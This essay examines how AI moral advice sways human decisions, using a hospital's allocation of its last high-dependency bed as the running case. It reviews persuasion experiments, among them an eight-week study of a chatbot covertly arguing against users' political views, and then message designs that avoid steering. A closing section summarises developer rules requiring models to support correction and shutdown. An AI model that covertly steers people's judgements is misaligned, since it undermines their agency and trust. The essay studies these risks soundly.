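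The program needs a broad list of values and a standard for judging how serious a conflict is, though van der Waa and colleagues are right that it does not need a final ranking of those values. Choosing the list and the standard involves moral decisions, so the hospital's engineers should not do it alone. The ethics committee could settle the list and the thresholds and give them to the nurses in writing, so that the nurses know which kinds of conflict the program cannot detect. Staff and patients also need a way to report conflicts that the program has missed, because they may know things it has no field for, such as how long the woman on the trolley has been waiting.

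## How moral advice from AI changes people's judgements

Once the information layer has flagged the allocation of the last high-dependency bed as an ethical conflict, the program has to alert the nurse. Its designers could make it display "Recommended: patient B", with or without reasons. That would be steering, which means moving an operator towards one answer by recommendation, framing, order, default or removal of options. The nurse would still make the final decision, but in several experiments many people changed their moral judgement to fit the advice they received, and some of them regarded the result as entirely their own.

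### Advice with and without reasons

Designers often attach reasons to a recommendation, hoping that operators will check the reasons and reject bad advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested how much difference the reasons make. In May 2023, they asked people online whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley.

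Before answering, each participant read a question and an answer about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers used two answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, one in favour of the sacrifice and one against. Some participants read the whole answer, while others read only the recommendation, without the argument for it. The researchers attributed the text either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". They analysed the responses of the 1,269 people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

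| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

When ChatGPT gave an argument with its advice, approval of the sacrifice differed by 43 percentage points depending on which way it had advised. Without an argument, the difference was 54 points. Krügel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of advice with and without an argument. If the argument had persuaded people, removing it should have weakened the advice's effect. Participants rated the advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29), but they were no more likely to follow it. An explanation on the nurse's screen might therefore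 make a recommendation seem better founded without making her judgement more independent of it.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing, so they welcome any advice that gets them out of one and justify their answer afterwards. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than those who read the same words from a "moral advisor", but found it more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 when it included an argument). Krügel and colleagues take this as evidence of justification afterwards, inferring that people exaggerated the plausibility to make up for the missing authority.

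That inference is shaky because, although the researchers assigned the sources at random, participants chose whether to follow the advice. People who distrust chatbots may follow a chatbot's advice only when it seems unusually plausible to them, and the ratings would then differ even if nobody was rationalising.

The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far each recommendation moved people from their own view. Earlier surveys found that most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, which suggests that the advice to push had a large effect. The arguments were only a few sentences long, and the researchers did not compare good arguments with bad ones.

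The ChatGPT text is also old, and newer models may argue better. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

One experiment did find that it matters whether an AI gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia eighteen moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from several actors posing as participants on a video call, from a supposed AI that gave only its choice, or from a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of ethical justification. The AI's answers were recordings in a synthetic voice. On twelve of the dilemmas, the researchers chose answers that went against common moral opinion.

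The AI that gave reasons influenced people much more than the one that did not, and about as much as the human majority. People who heard the human majority agreed aloud but then wrote something else on their private forms for 56% of their answers. With the reasoning AI, only 2.6% of spoken and written answers differed. One participant who had heard its reasons said, "I felt that the authorship was mine".

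The groups were small, and the paper's description of its conformity score is confusing. The reference answers come from the control group, yet closeness to them counts as conformity to advice that was meant to contradict that group. The result still conflicts with that of Krügel and colleagues, perhaps because hearing spoken justifications eighteen times in a row affects people differently from reading a single answer. But neither experiment supports the hope that giving reasons makes advice safe, since reasons made no detectable difference to the advice's influence in one and increased it in the other.

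### Cadets who changed their answers twice

Members of the public have little reason to hold firm views about trolley problems, but *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets (average age 19) whose course included training in ethical decisions. For three months, the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and assess threats. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

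The cadets then faced a dilemma about a war, with five possible answers. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million. The three options in between divided the deaths between the two groups. Each cadet answered first without advice, then after a written recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths, and finally after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

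After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The share was almost the same whether the recommendation came from the robot (49%) or the human (48%), although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 of the 30 ended with exactly their original answer.

The reasons cadets gave changed along with their answers. Among those with a robot adviser, the share who mentioned the total number of deaths fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Very few wrote that they were simply doing what the adviser said. Some who distrusted the robot's morals still changed their answer and gave a reason of their own, such as that fewer people would die. An investigator who read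 only those explanations could easily conclude that the advice had no effect.

About half the cadets did not change their answer after the first recommendation. Many refused to trade civilian lives for fewer deaths overall, and one wrote, "Civilians still should not die in military engagement". A settled principle may protect people from advice that conflicts with it. People have less of this protection in the dilemma over the last bed, because no rule as clear as the one against killing civilians favours either patient.

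Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after being reminded of them. But the cadets may have followed whichever advice came last. They all received the recommendations in the same order, and the second pointed back towards the answers most cadets had started with, so both explanations predict the same result. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would have helped to separate the two explanations. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so nobody knows how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway.

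Tossell and colleagues conclude from these results that a system should present competing values together. Their experiment did not test this, because every cadet received the values one at a time. The proposal is still plausible, because a cadet who sees both at once cannot be swayed first by one and then by the other.

### Effects that last two weeks

Advice that changes a nurse's values could affect many of her later decisions, not just one. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, looked for lasting effects in 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated eight everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

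After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them returned after 14 to 16 days to rate the scenarios once more.

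When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later, though only 26 of the people who returned had this kind of conversation. Ratings did not change significantly after neutral conversations. The chatbot had a weak and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved.

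The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so regression to the mean might explain some of the change. Someone who gives an unusually high rating once will tend to give a more moderate one next time, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also claim that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likable and convincing. But a person can notice an attempt at persuasion without finding the speaker more convincing, so the equal ratings do not establish that participants were unaware.

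A larger experiment avoided the problem of regression to the mean by randomly assigning people to opposite kinds of persuasion. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. The 124 participants judged twenty dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. On average, they exchanged only two or three messages with the chatbot about each dilemma.

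The two groups had similar moral leanings at the start. After the discussions, each group leaned further towards its chatbot's way of reasoning. The groups then differed by 0.90 standard deviations on a measure of rule-based thinking and by 0.98 on a measure of outcome-based thinking. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take these lasting differences as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. The differences may also partly reflect participants' memory of their previous answers, since they answered the same twenty dilemmas each time.

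### Advice to cheat and advice to be honest

All these experiments measured opinions about imaginary cases, but Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, measured behaviour that affected people's pay. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Higher numbers earned more money, and honest reports would average 3.5. Most participants first read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, written by either another person or GPT-J, an early language model.

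People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already cheating. AI advice to cheat raised the average to 4.59, but AI advice to be honest barely changed it (4.00). Human advice had almost the same effects, with averages of 4.58 and 3.92. Unlike Krügel and colleagues' study, this experiment included a group without advice, so it shows that the advice to cheat changed behaviour and the advice to be honest did not.

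Telling people that an AI had written the advice did not reduce its influence. Those who knew reported an average of 4.61 after its advice to cheat, practically the same as those who did not know. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told the second group that there was a 50% chance that an AI had written the text. But *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result from a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Labelling messages about public policy as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels.

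Leib and colleagues also asked participants to divide responsibility for their report between themselves and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). The average was 28 for those who knew the adviser was an AI and 27 for those who knew it was human. Participants held themselves mostly responsible and assigned about the same share to an AI adviser as to a human one.

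People earned more by following the advice to cheat, and Leib and colleagues think the advice gave them an excuse for something they already wanted to do. An operator can face a similar temptation when no money is involved. A nurse may accept a program's recommended placement more readily if it spares her an argument with a consultant than if it makes her night harder. This is an inference from the die-rolling task, which did not involve a duty to anyone else.

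### Where the influence was weak

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

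Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, these shifts corresponded to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage discussion of economics. But even for people who did encounter its arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity is not the whole explanation. The chatbot's remarks about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the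 open conversation, and came up while people were trying to do something else.

The bed program, by contrast, would address the exact question the nurse has to answer, when she has to answer it, in every case it flags. Velez and colleagues' results are therefore reassuring about passing remarks that might slowly change an operator's values, but much less so about a recommendation on the decision screen. An earlier test on the same platform supports this distinction. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later.

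What an AI says affects people's judgements even at the moment of decision. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient would live longer with the transplant, and the other had more dependent children. A supposed AI gave participants randomly chosen statements about their own values, such as that they cared more about life expectancy than about dependants, without recommending a patient.

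In the first of three studies, 91 participants received the statement after making ten choices, and it had no detectable effect on their next ten. In the second, 322 participants took part, and the statement came before any choices. People told that they favoured life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, against 45% for people told nothing, a difference just short of statistical significance. Telling people that they favoured dependants had no clear effect. In the third study, with 369 participants, the statement about life expectancy had a clear effect when it supposedly came from "expert psychologists" (60% against 40%) but not when it came from an AI (45%).

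One explanation for the first result is that people who have worked out their own rule are harder to influence. A hospital might therefore ask the nurse to record her own judgement before she sees any advice. This may not be enough, though, since the cadets all recorded an answer first and nearly half still changed it. They had answered only one question, which may be too little practice to form a firm rule.

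### What applies to trained operators

The experiments on moral advice give good reason to expect that a recommendation can influence an operator's judgement. The effect appeared in members of the public, students and cadets, with written and spoken advice, and in hypothetical choices and paid behaviour. It may also occur among health care professionals, since many participants in the Dutch triage experiment deferred to what they believed was medical opinion.

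These experiments cannot establish how large the effect would be in a hospital. A nurse knows more about pneumonia than most people know about trolley problems, has protocols to consult, and may have to explain her choice to a patient's family, all of which could make her more resistant to bad advice. But she is also tired, has a cardiac arrest to attend to, and has seen the program place hundreds of patients sensibly, which could make her less resistant. None of the experiments compared experienced operators with novices under such conditions, so it is unclear which influences would be stronger.

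A hospital may not be able to solve the problem by choosing sceptical staff. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model's counterarguments affected the moral judgements of younger and older people, and found that neither general trust in AI nor previous experience with language models predicted the effect. Several of the cadets said they did not trust a computer's morals, yet as a group they changed their answers about as often as those with a human adviser.

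The evidence on lasting effects is even harder to apply. Teng et al. and Lyu et al. showed that people's ratings of particular scenarios can stay changed for two weeks after they discuss those scenarios. But a nurse sees a different pair of patients each time, and she gets a one-line recommendation rather than a discussion. It is still unknown whether months of recommendations in favour of younger patients would change how she values older ones.

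Changing one's mind after advice is not always a failure of judgement. A cadet who reads a recommendation to protect civilians may realise that he had given them too little thought, and a nurse may learn from the program that the man's blood pressure is falling. In Kavathatzopoulos's terms, both could still be thinking autonomously. The experiments recorded only answers and a few explanations, so they cannot show whether people who changed their minds had reconsidered the problem or given in.

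Krügel and colleagues' results are worrying because people's answers depended so heavily on which recommendation they received. If two equally careful nurses would give the bed to different patients only because the program recommended different names, the recommendation has largely determined the decision. The engineers who set the program's weights and the hospital that approved them then have to justify the choice along with the nurse.

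## Ways to present an ethical conflict without recommending an answer

If a name on the nurse's screen can settle who gets the last high-dependency bed, the program's designers could leave the name out, but they would still have to decide what to show instead. Kavathatzopoulos requires the communication layer to inform operators, leave the decision to them, and prompt autonomous thinking. A message that reads "Bed conflict, please resolve" informs the nurse and leaves the decision to her, but she can still answer it without thinking it through.

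Elsewhere, Kavathatzopoulos suggests that a computer could block people's natural tendency towards heteronomy by reminding them how varied and complex a moral problem is. Computers can also store many considerations and combine them systematically, which makes gaps easier to notice. A nurse who starts from "the young always come first" may hesitate if she sees everyone the choice affects. Kavathatzopoulos offers no data for this idea, and someone with two minutes to spare may find a long list too much to take in and fall back on a simple rule.

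Kavathatzopoulos, in *Simulation and support in ethical decision making*, lists seven features of a suitable support system. It must not let users treat it as a moral authority or present them with a ready-made set of principles. It should help them free themselves from moral fixations and authorities, organise the facts, weigh the relevant values against each other, and work through the problem systematically. It should also force them to justify their decisions in terms of the interests and values at stake. In the hospital, the nurse might have to explain her choice in a text box before the bed assignment goes through. A written reason would not prove that she thought before choosing, because the military cadets who changed their answers after advice also gave reasons of their own.

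### Mapping interests with EthXpert

In *Computer Aided Ethical IT Systems Design*, Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju describe EthXpert, a program built on this theory. They present it as a tool for IT system designers, although it is not specific to any audience or kind of problem. The user goes through three steps and repeats them as the analysis grows. A hospital ethics committee could use it to prepare a policy for the last high-dependency bed.

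1. The committee draws a network of stakeholders and the relations between them. It might start with the two patients, then add their families, the nurse, the ward staff who would look after whoever misses out, and the patients already in the unit.
2. It notes how each stakeholder's interests affect the others. For example, the surgeon wants close monitoring for the man, which works against the woman's interest in a fair queue.
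3. It uses these notes to work out how each possible solution would affect everyone on the map.

The third step might produce a table like this one:

| Solution | Woman with pneumonia | Man who is bleeding | Patient already in the unit | Ward nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed to the woman | Gets close monitoring after nine hours | Staff may notice blood loss too late | Stays | Take on an unstable surgical patient |
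| Bed to the man | Breathing may worsen between checks | Gets close monitoring | Stays | Take on a patient with worsening pneumonia |
| Move somebody out | Gets close monitoring | Gets close monitoring | Leaves early and may get worse | Take on a recovering patient |

Moving somebody out helps both waiting patients but puts a third person at risk. That person's doctor and family now belong on the map, so the committee returns to the first step.

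Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju describe other tools that give users more guidance, including SoDIS, which prompts users with questions about known causes of moral problems, and ETHOS, in which users score the alternatives according to ethical theories. They left such theories out of EthXpert because theories can make the analysis too complex and distract users from blocking their own heteronomous thinking. Comparing alternatives with theory can also give users "false comfort" that a premature analysis is complete. If a utilitarian score favoured the man, for instance, the committee might stop there. EthXpert never marks an analysis as finished, so users have to decide when it is, and they remain responsible for whether it was good enough.

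This avoids borrowed authority, but a committee that has never considered fairness to people who wait will get no reminder of it from an empty map. EthXpert also still relies on some moral theory. Its last step concerns how solutions affect people's interests, which suits reasoning about consequences better than duties such as keeping a promise to someone who has died. The open ending doesn't guarantee more thought either, because a committee in a hurry can decide after five minutes that it has finished.

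Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju report "very positive results" from using EthXpert on the design of different IT systems. Test groups found stakeholders and interests that they had missed in earlier analyses, and almost all participants thought the procedure suited to improving their ethical problem-solving, although there were complaints about the interface. They report no participant numbers, scores or comparison group. People often notice more when they go over a problem a second time, with or without software. A fairer test would have given half the groups blank paper instead of EthXpert for the second round, and checked whether finding more stakeholders and interests led to better decisions.

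EthXpert is also too slow for a nurse with ten minutes. The hospital could prepare the map in advance so that she only has to compare solutions, but then somebody else would have chosen whose interests she sees.

### Making the operator think first

A quicker method is to have operators commit to a view before they see any advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, with 199 participants. Some had to decide before an AI's suggestion appeared, some had to request the suggestion, and some had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital that chose a design by staff satisfaction might pick the least protective one. The designs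 also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

Many of the cadets changed answers they had already recorded, so committing to a view first probably works best in moral cases if no recommendation follows.

Other designs ask the user questions. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2020) proposed an assistant that helps people examine their own moral reasoning without giving them conclusions. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to medicine, with a system that questions doctors about their decisions instead of advising them. If the nurse chose the man, a reflection machine might ask whether she had noticed that the woman's oxygen level was falling.

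That question is fair only if the system would have asked her an equally pointed one about the man's blood pressure had she chosen the woman. If it questions only one of the choices, it steers her just as a recommendation would, but less openly.

There is some evidence that questions make people think harder. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements about divisive topics were logically sound. Those who received questions from an AI were better at spotting flawed statements than those who received its explanations, even though the AI was always correct.

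Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). It gives people evidence for and against the options they are considering, without a recommendation to accept or reject. This suits ethical conflicts well because every option in one has something against it by definition. For example, a nurse choosing which of two patients gets a bed could select "bed to the woman" and see her nine-hour wait and falling oxygen as evidence for it, and the danger to the man as evidence against it.

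*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with such evidence than with recommendations, and relied less on the AI. But they were slightly more likely to make mistakes when the AI was right.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that recommended investments with one that built on people's own reasoning. The second led to slightly better outcomes and fitted people's thinking better, but the first required less effort and gave them more new ideas.

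A system can also show the same problem from several ethical points of view. *Navigating the ethical maze through design action research* describes a web-based tool that does this for leaders and organisations. Users are less likely to treat several ethical theories shown side by side as an authority than a single one, though EthXpert's developers would probably object to using the theories.

Most experiments on these designs used tasks with a right answer or a measurable result. They show that the way a system presents information can change how many mistakes people make. It is less clear whether the same designs help someone weigh two patients' claims when neither choice is a mistake.

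### Two versions of one warning

Suppose the designers write this message for the nurse:

> Urgent bed conflict. Recommended: bed 6 to patient B, a 45-year-old father with life-threatening bleeding. Patient A, 79, can go to an ordinary ward. Patient B will move in two minutes. Choose OK or Override.

They could also write this one:

A program that assigns hospital beds could show staff this message: "One high-dependency bed is free, and two patients need it. The program has not chosen between them. A 45-year-old man is bleeding after surgery and has waited 20 minutes. His blood pressure is 96/58, down from 118/74 at 2.30. A 79-year-old woman has pneumonia and has waited 9 hours. Her oxygen saturation is 90%, down from 94% at midnight. On an ordinary ward, staff would check either patient every four hours instead of every hour. The program has no data on how many nurses are on each ward tonight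 or what treatment either patient wants. You can give the bed to the man, give it to the woman, look for somebody in the unit who could safely leave, or do something else. Please record the reasons against your choice. If you do not answer by 3.20, the program will call the duty doctor. Until then, it will not assign the bed."

The wording of the short message favours the man even without the word "Recommended". It calls his bleeding "life-threatening" and mentions that he is a father, but describes the woman only by her age. "Can go to an ordinary ward" sounds like a medical judgement that she will be safe there, when it means only that such a bed exists. The word "Override" presents any other choice as an act against the system. The longer message gives each patient's diagnosis, waiting time and most worrying measurement in the same order, without adjectives describing severity.

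The short message also puts patient B before patient A, so the nurse sees an answer before she reads about patient A. The longer message also has to put one patient first, but the program picks its order at random each time.

If the nurse is helping with a cardiac arrest and doesn't respond to the short message, the system gives the man the bed after two minutes, and her silence looks like consent in the log. If she doesn't respond to the longer message, the system calls a doctor, and the committee's rule for unanswered warnings would apply only if the doctor didn't respond either.

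The most serious difference may be that the short message omits the woman's nine-hour wait, her falling oxygen level, the possibility of moving somebody out of the unit, and the gaps in the program's data. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* (2021), a conceptual article about intensive care, describes a theory that experts under pressure consider possible actions one at a time and stop at the first that seems workable. A nurse who starts with a workable recommendation may never consider the third option, moving somebody out.

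Clinical staff could find the longer message unfamiliar, because many of them hand over patients using SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation). The longer message has roughly the first three parts but no recommendation, so the hospital would have to explain that the omission is deliberate.

The longer message also takes more time to read. It has nearly 140 words and the short one about 35, a difference of about half a minute at an ordinary reading speed. For the 67 flags in the earlier example, most of them false alarms, that adds more than half an hour. The designers could reduce the reading time by keeping the layout fixed, so that the nurse knows where to look, and changing only the order of the patients.

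### Is any presentation neutral?

Even the longer message can influence the nurse, because it includes the patients' ages, which might trigger a reflex to save the younger one. But leaving out the ages would hide something that affects how well each patient is likely to recover.

*Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* argues that a system that presents only information can still influence the decision. It describes an experiment in which McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked physicians to choose between surgery and radiation. Most preferred surgery when they read that 90% of patients survived it, but only half did when they read that 10% died. The article also cites research on defaults, which found that 99% of people in Austria, where people were organ donors unless they opted out, counted as donors, compared with 12% in Germany, where they had to opt in. Austria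 and Germany differ in other ways, so this comparison is less convincing than the experiment with physicians, in which only the wording changed.

Designers also unavoidably influence the decision by filtering the data. According to the article, an intensive care patient generates a median of 1,348 data points a day. A message about two such patients has to leave out nearly everything, and whoever sets the filter decides what is important enough to include. For example, a filter designed to help doctors stabilise patients may delay them in realising that it is time to stop treatment and relieve suffering.

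The objection is right that a system cannot avoid all influence, but some presentations steer the operator less than others. The nurse has to read one patient's details first, but the program does not have to preselect a patient, describe only one of them as a parent, or start a two-minute countdown. Designers can remove influences like these three without withholding anything she needs to know. They can try to keep the remaining influences from consistently pushing in one direction, and tell the operator about them.

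Suppose that, in evenly balanced cases, nurses give the bed to the first patient on the screen 55% of the time. If the program always lists the younger patient first, younger patients get 55% of the beds in these cases and older patients get 45%. If it randomises the order, each group gets about half. This is fairer over a year, but an individual patient may still lose the bed because the program randomly listed them second. The nurse should therefore know that the order is random.

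Designers can give survival figures in both their hopeful and frightening versions instead of choosing one: "Of 100 patients like him, 90 survive and 10 die." The article on critical care also recommends counts of people over percentages, because patients and doctors understand counts better.

Showing opposed considerations together is another remedy, which Tossell and colleagues recommended after their experiment with the cadets. The bed program could show both patients side by side, with the reasons for and against each choice. But if one patient has a strong claim and the other a very weak one, giving them equal space makes the case look closer than it is. Designers should show the same categories of information for both patients without padding the shorter list.

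Since decision support will influence doctors anyway, the article on critical care instead proposes "value-aware" systems whose influence matches the professional values of the staff and the personal values of the patient. In its simplest example, a patient has asked not to be resuscitated, and the system lets staff start the resuscitation protocol easily but does not start it by default. The system could also follow the team's conversations to learn which values they are considering, and act as a devil's advocate, because it is not subject to the social pressure to agree with the group.

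This is persuasive when one patient has clearly stated a wish. The case of the last bed is harder, because two patients want it and the system can't arrange the screen to suit both. Matching the presentation to the nurse's values is also risky. If she tends to favour younger patients, a system that learned this from her could present her own bias as if it were independent support. The article suggests that, under time pressure, the system should show only alternatives the user would probably prefer to their own choice. Those are unlikely to remind her of someone whose interests she habitually overlooks. The devil's advocate suits this case better, although the article proposes it without testing it.

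Kavathatzopoulos's own requirement is not neutral either. He wants the presentation to make people reflect, and his 2014 paper's sources on ethical decision support include Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, a book about influencing choices through the way they are presented. He wants to influence how the nurse decides, while a recommendation influences which patient she chooses. But changing how she decides can also change whom she chooses. A nurse who reflects for longer may be less moved by the sight of the woman on a trolley, and so more likely to choose the man. She would still be better able to explain and defend her choice than if she had been shown a countdown.

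Operators also need a way to say that a warning is wrong. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) proposes five grounds on which outsiders could challenge machines that make moral decisions: the machine's ethics, its information about the situation, its ability to give reasons for its decisions, its performance in practice, and whether people can evaluate and override it. On similar grounds, a nurse could object that the program left out the patient's wishes, that the waiting time is wrong, that the warning came without a reason, that the bed listed as free has a broken monitor, or that she cannot enter the option she wants.

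Aijaz acknowledges that health care does not always leave time to contest a decision immediately. The bed program could therefore offer a single button marked "This warning is wrong or incomplete" and ask for details at the end of the shift. Someone who can change the program would then have to read the complaints. Aijaz also notes that complaints get attention more easily once a problem affects a whole community, so the hospital should look into a serious complaint without waiting for a pattern.

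### When withholding advice could cost lives

If the program's recommendation would be better than the nurse's judgement, withholding it may lead to a death. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) describes an algorithm that gives such recommendations on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions.

Suppose that 100 times a year, two patients in a hospital need the same bed, and each time exactly one of them will die without it. If nurses choose that patient 70 times and the program would do so 80 times, nurses who always followed the program would save ten more people a year. Leaving the nurses to decide alone would harm patients, so the nurses' interest in thinking for themselves is not a good enough reason to withhold the program's advice.

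Some of those deaths might happen even with the advice. Doctors who feel that a recommendation threatens their freedom of choice may act against it, a reaction called psychological reactance. The article on critical care cites research in which recommendations intended to make treatment safer and more effective sometimes had the opposite effect for this reason. The advice may also do harm more slowly. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich warns that relying on automated ethical advice could weaken people's ability to reflect and decide for themselves. If it did, nurses would be less able to catch the 20 cases a year that the program gets wrong. It isn't certain that either effect would outweigh ten lives.

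The hospital can keep much of the program's benefit by having it forecast outcomes without recommending a choice. Each patient's risk of dying on an ordinary ward is a factual question, and a program may well estimate it better than a nurse can. It can show her that about 30 in 100 patients like the man would die there, and about 20 in 100 like the woman, without indicating how much the woman's nine-hour wait should count. If the nurse cares mostly about survival, she will usually make the choice the program would have recommended. The figures may still influence her, since a risk of death looks more precise than a claim to fair treatment, but hiding a reliable forecast to avoid this would be hard to justify to either family.

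There is also no point in withholding an answer when nothing is left to weigh. If a senior doctor has just confirmed that the woman can safely go to an ordinary ward, the program should display that plainly. If the hospital believes that the higher risk of death should always determine the choice, its ethics committee can adopt that as a public rule and have the program apply it. The committee and the hospital would then be responsible for the rule, instead of presenting it to the nurse as advice and recording the result as her decision.

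In the remaining conflicts, which no rule settles, the program's designers would have to rank the values themselves to recommend anything. The best reason to leave these conflicts to the nurse is that she can learn things by looking and asking that are unavailable to the program, such as whether the woman wants intensive treatment at all. If nurses turned out to add nothing in such cases and patients died as a result, the argument for withholding recommendations would be much weaker.

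### What developers tell their models to do

General-purpose AI models face a similar problem whenever a user seems about to make a mistake. OpenAI's public Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Model Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

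The passage closest to the nurse's situation concerns users who might regret a request, such as someone about to send an angry email. As quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for such restraint. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

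The Spec also covers models that act on their own. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. The bed program divides its work in the same way. More generally, when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. It should also point out errors and risks, and answer questions about how it used a person's information fully and accurately. Mowshowitz adds that models should flag disagreements with their overseers' decisions but must still support correction and shutdown.

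These rules protect the user's final decision, but they allow more influence than Kavathatzopoulos would. A model that warns someone about an angry email raises the reasons against sending it and may leave out the reasons for sending it. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, mentioned avoiding "steering users with an agenda", and the current Model Spec tells models to approach questions objectively by default. Together, they rule out hidden purposes and slanted answers but still allow open advice.

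The Spec may also be least helpful in the hardest cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult. Most people would agree that somebody should reread an angry email before sending it, but it is much harder to decide which of two patients should get the only bed. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the text is evidence of what the company wants, not of how its models behave.

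Microsoft's rules put more weight on stopping. On 14 September 2026, the company released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which will guide how it develops models from 2027. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing its task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

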